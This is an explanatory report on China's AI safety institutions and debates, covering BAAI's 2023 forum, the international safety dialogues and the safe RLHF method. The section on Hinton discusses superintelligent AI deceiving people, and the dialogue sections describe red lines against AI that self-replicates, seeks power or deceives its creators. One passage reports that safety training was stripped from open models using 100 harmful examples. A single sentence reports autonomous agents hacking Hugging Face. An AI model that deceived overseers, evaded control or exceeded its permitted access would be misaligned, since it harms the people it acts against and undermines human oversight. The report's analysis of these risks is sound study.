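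Zeng also helped to build a national organisation. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. In September 2024 Zeng gave a speech at the UN with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". An organisation with that Chinese name launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts "safety" first, possibly to suit a foreign audience.

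The association is a network of existing institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua, Zeng's Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two think tanks with government ties. At the launch, the organisers circulated a paper that called for scientific agreement on red lines, and for warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The paper goes further than the 2023 statement, which proposed no measures.

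At first, the association lacked the means to do any of this. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The association's website existed only in English. Its leaders said that the government supported it, but the exact relationship was unclear. Singer and colleagues thought that the government probably supported it more because China wanted to take part in global discussions than because it feared catastrophe.

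The association's record was still thin in October 2026, when MIRI updated its memo. The memo names Zeng among the association's leaders, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, and quotes a general line from the website about the importance of AI governance. It mentions no model tests, research or agreements with foreign institutes. The association may have done more, since the memo is mostly a collection of quotations. Several members do test models, but they were already doing so before the association existed.

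## The Beijing conference of June 2023 and the newsletter AI Safety in China

On 9 June 2023, ten days after the extinction statement, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened its annual conference in Zhongguancun, the capital's technology district. BAAI is a non-profit research institute. Universities and companies, including Tsinghua, Baidu and ByteDance, set it up in 2018 with support from the science ministry and Beijing's city government, and it was among the first in China to build large language models. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some by video. Most accounts date the conference to 9 and 10 June, but China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) adds the 11th.

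The opening morning was mostly about progress in AI. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, said that ChatGPT was leading a new industrial revolution, according to a press report translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. He expected AI to produce new forms of intelligence, including superintelligence, that would be more valuable and more disruptive, and he asked for international cooperation. BAAI released a family of open-source models, including the language model Aquila, which it said met China's data requirements. China Policy doubted that the training data, which included internet sources such as Wikipedia, would satisfy the CAC's proposed rules.

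Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the forum on AI safety and alignment, which ran all day on Saturday 10 June. OpenAI's Sam Altman opened it by video, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk. The advance programme in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) also listed Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and sessions on the safety of Chinese language models.

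Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, appears to have spoken by video on the Friday, outside the forum. Max Tegmark of MIT, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter, followed him. Tegmark told the audience that "many prominent Chinese researchers" had signed the extinction statement, although only three Chinese scientists were on the first list of signatories.

### What Altman asked for

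Altman was speaking to a Chinese audience, although his company's chatbot was not available in China. He predicted that AI would surpass human experts in nearly every field within ten years, and he asked for two kinds of international cooperation. First, he wanted many countries to help write norms and standards that would put the same guardrails on very advanced AI everywhere. Second, he wanted a way for countries to trust that such systems were being developed safely, and to verify it. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) reports that he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

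Altman suggested that, as a first step, researchers share their safety findings while keeping their intellectual property. He also wanted Chinese scientists to work on alignment, saying that the problem "requires the best minds from around the world" (Zheng, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*). One approach he mentioned was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

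Verification was the hardest part of Altman's proposal. Nuclear inspectors can measure and seal uranium, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it, and tests may not reveal what it can do. Altman acknowledged that the proposal would be difficult. His support for common rules also had limits, as Zheng notes that a few weeks earlier he had said OpenAI might leave the European Union if the bloc passed its proposed AI law. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the Global Times that geopolitical tension would make it hard to agree on international rules, though cooperation in some areas might be possible. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

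### Hinton and LeCun on machines that outthink people

Hinton's talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", compared two ways of building a machine that learns. He had given a lecture with the same title in Cambridge two weeks earlier, and his abstract for it, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), sets out the comparison. An ordinary digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so the same model can run on many machines, but this takes a lot of energy. The alternative, which Hinton calls mortal computation, uses cheap, low-power analog hardware and lets the learning process exploit the quirks of a particular device. What the device learns works only on that device and is lost when the device fails. A newer device can learn to imitate the older one's answers, but this is slow.

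Digital copies can share what they learn much faster. A thousand copies of a model can each read different books and then average the changes to their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that every copy benefits from all the books. Hinton had started looking at mortal computation as a way to save energy. Comparing it with digital computation led him to believe that digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge.

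Hinton told the Beijing audience that superintelligence might therefore arrive much sooner than he used to think. His greatest fear was that such systems would become extremely good at deception, because a machine that can deceive people can get them to act on its behalf. He knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he saw one small advantage, which is that AI did not evolve and so may lack the aggressive goals of humans and their ancestors. But he also expected bad actors to use AI to manipulate voters and win wars, and they would give a machine a reason to deceive people, which fast learning alone does not.

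LeCun thought that the existing technology was much further from human intelligence. According to a rough transcript on the Chinese technology site PingWest, he said that language models have no knowledge of the reality behind the text they learn from, and that much human knowledge never appears in text. They also produce one word at a time without planning the whole answer. He used a simple formula to argue that this should fail. If each word has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and these errors are independent, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one percent, the probability is about 37 percent for 100 words and 0.004 percent for 1,000. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and a model can recover if it checks its work.

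LeCun proposed a different design, which nobody had yet built in full. Its core is a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The system uses this model to compare several sequences of actions and chooses the one with the lowest total "cost", a measure of how bad the predicted result is. Designers could build in some costs as safety guardrails that the system cannot alter. LeCun argued that this would make the system controllable, because it would have to satisfy the guardrails every time it acted.

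Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University raised the possibility that the costs would not work as intended. LeCun replied that designing them would take careful engineering, but that one error would not let AI escape and take over the world. He added that developers might have to train some costs on human ratings, as they already do with the reward models behind chatbots. This weakens his guarantee, because a system that searches hard for the lowest measured cost will also find the cases where the measure is wrong, and the better it plans, the more of them it can find.

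LeCun predicted that "certainly within 5 years" nobody in their right mind would be using language models that generate text this way. Three and a half years later, developers were still using them. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* describes a paper that BAAI itself published in *Nature* in February 2026, on handling text, images and video by predicting the next token, the small unit of data a model generates. AI has also produced proofs for famous open problems in mathematics, which are hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that these systems cannot really reason. He was more accurate about perception, since even the best models still misread images that people find easy.

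Hinton's expectation of rapid progress has held up better than LeCun's forecast. This also undermines LeCun's reassurance about safety, which depended on AI designs changing. He had said that if superintelligence turned out to be a language model of the current kind, "of course we should be scared".

### Russell, Yao and Huang on control

LeCun and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI with aircraft but drew different lessons. LeCun said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, and that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. Russell spoke at the forum with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner. According to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell said that aircraft engineers can show how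 a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but that developers of language models cannot explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings in the same way. If Russell is right, careful engineering will not be enough until there is a science to base it on.

Russell worried most about competition between companies that had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk. Yao worried more about the machines' owners. An owner might want to change other people's behaviour and hide that aim inside a complicated program, so a machine that obeyed its owner perfectly could still harm everyone else. He thought countries had a short time to agree on how to govern AI, before very advanced systems existed and an arms race began.

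Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's director, spoke at the forum about how hard it would be to control something more intelligent than people. According to Concordia AI's summary, he thought people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. He sounded more confident in Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), where he said that AI and people are both unpredictable, and that ethics and law have proved able to govern people. But laws work on people partly because no individual is far cleverer than everyone else combined, whereas a superintelligent machine might be.

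Huang had been thinking about the subject since at least 2015, when he wrote an article about a machine "superbrain". He signed the pause letter in 2023. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that by mid-2025 he preferred speeding up defences to slowing AI down.

### Did cooperation follow?

From 18 to 20 October 2023, four months after the Beijing conference, more than 20 experts from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Yao and Russell convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao and Russell had shared the stage in Beijing, and Zhang had also been there, so the Beijing conference may have helped bring the group together.

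Some participants signed a joint statement that, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, described AI as a possible "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades." The signatories called on governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability and submit them to outside audits. They also wanted governments to agree on red lines and shut down any system that crossed them, and wanted both developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and governance.

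Later dialogues defined the red lines in more detail. Participants in Beijing in 2024 wanted to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power or deceive its creators. In Venice later that year, the group added that developers should have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains. Hinton joined the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, and the London declaration followed in 2026. None of these documents binds a government or a company.

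Governments moved more slowly. In November 2023 Wu Zhaohui represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where China signed the joint declaration. There he called for AI to remain under human control, a subject that does not appear in the press report of his June speech.

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but more than two years passed before they set up a new dialogue. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the dialogue on 20 September 2026. He had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Less than two weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which China denied. The presidents' summit that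 followed ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two sides only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Such a system would be easier to agree on than what Altman had asked for, but it would also do less, because a country would learn about an incident without being able to check how the other side builds its systems. It is also doubtful that anyone would answer an alert, since American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

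The forum probably helped bring about the scientists' meetings, but recent events probably did more to prompt the official dialogue of 2026. In July 2026, for example, 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The first issues of AI Safety in China

Concordia AI launched its English-language newsletter after the forum. The first issue covers about three months and must have appeared after 15 August 2023, because it discusses a document published that day. Concordia AI planned to publish roughly every two weeks on China's role in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models", meaning the most capable ones.

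This focus guided the choice of stories. The issue began with the UN Security Council meeting at which Yi Zeng spoke and Robin Li's speech on loss of control, then covered a model AI law that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had written to influence the official one. Under their draft, companies would need a permit to develop or provide AI products on a "negative list". To get one, they would have to show that they could keep the AI safe and controllable, and people would have to be able to take over from an automated service at any point. Concordia AI acknowledged that most of the draft was about promoting innovation and that its own analysis covered only the treatment of frontier risks. It also noted that the academy was not generally considered a key influence on AI policy.

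AI Safety in China judged the Interim Measures to be looser than the April draft and more favourable to the industry, and noted that they did not address extreme risks such as loss of control. It added that the algorithm registry and the security assessments could help manage such risks in the future. This is plausible, since the CAC can already demand information before a launch, but the assessments would need very different tests. The newsletter's fourth issue described an early draft of the national standard for testing generative AI services. The risks listed in that draft were matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, so a service could pass without anyone having examined whether people could shut it down.

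That fourth issue covered late September to early November. Concordia AI had delayed it to finish a longer report on AI safety in China. The issue discussed the British summit, the Ditchley Park dialogue and new ethics reviews for science and technology. From December 2023, independent experts would have to review certain highly autonomous decision-making systems before development. This requirement came closer to addressing the problem of control than anything in the Interim Measures, which do not cover research that stays out of public use.

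### Safe RLHF

The first issue also introduced alignment work by a laboratory at Peking University. The laboratory's "safe RLHF" is a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in which people judge a model's answers. The ordinary version uses a single score for everything people want, including helpfulness and safety, so a very helpful answer may score highest even though it is dangerous. For example, detailed instructions for opening a locked car would help a thief as much as an owner who has lost the key.

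Safe RLHF separates the judgements. A reward model learns to predict how helpful people will find an answer, and a cost model learns to predict how harmful they will find it. Training then looks for a language model that solves the following problem:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a question, y is the model's answer, R is the reward, C is the cost, d is the highest acceptable average cost, and E is the average over many questions and answers. The standard way to solve this problem is to combine the two scores into one quantity, E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and adjust the weight λ during training. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ can fall, so that helpfulness counts for relatively more. Developers therefore choose a limit on harm instead of guessing the right weight in advance.

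The limit applies only to the average. If a harmless answer has a cost of −1 and the limit is 0, a model can give one answer with a cost of 50 for every 99 harmless ones and stay within the limit. The limit is also used only during training, whereas the guardrails in LeCun's design check each answer when someone uses the model.

The laboratory used the method to train Beaver and found that it did better on safety measures than Alpaca. Both models are based on Meta's LLaMA, but Alpaca was a weak baseline because its developers had mainly taught it to follow instructions. Concordia AI said it was unclear how promising the method was. The fourth issue of its newsletter reported that researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities had removed the safety training from several open-source models with only 100 harmful examples and one hour on a single graphics processor. They did not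 test Beaver, but its safety also depends on fine-tuning that someone with the model's weights could try to reverse.

### The picture foreign readers get

A newsletter about extreme risks will naturally feature people who talk about them, so it cannot show how common their views are. The binding rules of summer 2023 were mostly about content, data and the duties of companies, but a foreign reader who relied on the newsletter alone might think that loss of control was a central concern of Chinese AI policy that year. Concordia AI also took part in much of what it reported. It co-hosted the forum, attended the British summit and led the translation of the model law, and its staff helped write an alignment survey that the fourth issue described. It says that it is independent of any government, but it promotes international cooperation on AI safety, and evidence of Chinese concern helps that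 cause.

When China's UN ambassador said that AI must stay under human control, Concordia AI took it as a sign that the government was aware of extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that party leaders had for years called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context suggested they meant national security. The ambassador's remark about a stop button is harder to explain that way, so the newsletter's reading was reasonable, though not the only one. The newsletter added that it remained to be seen whether China, or any government, would act.

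The introduction to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two of Concordia AI's staff, goes further. It calls AI safety "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated" and concludes that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". But two governments can both fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down, because each also fears falling behind the other.

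Logogram finds it unlikely that Chinese scientists talk about these risks only to impress foreigners, because many of the statements were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms and for Chinese audiences. Some of the scientists were also influential. Gao Wen, a co-author of the alignment survey, had led a Politburo study session on AI.

An institution's spending and staffing are better evidence of its priorities than its leaders' statements. Logogram judges that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, despite Huang's warnings and the forum it hosted. Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director started speaking publicly about safety more recently, has one of China's largest and best safety research groups.
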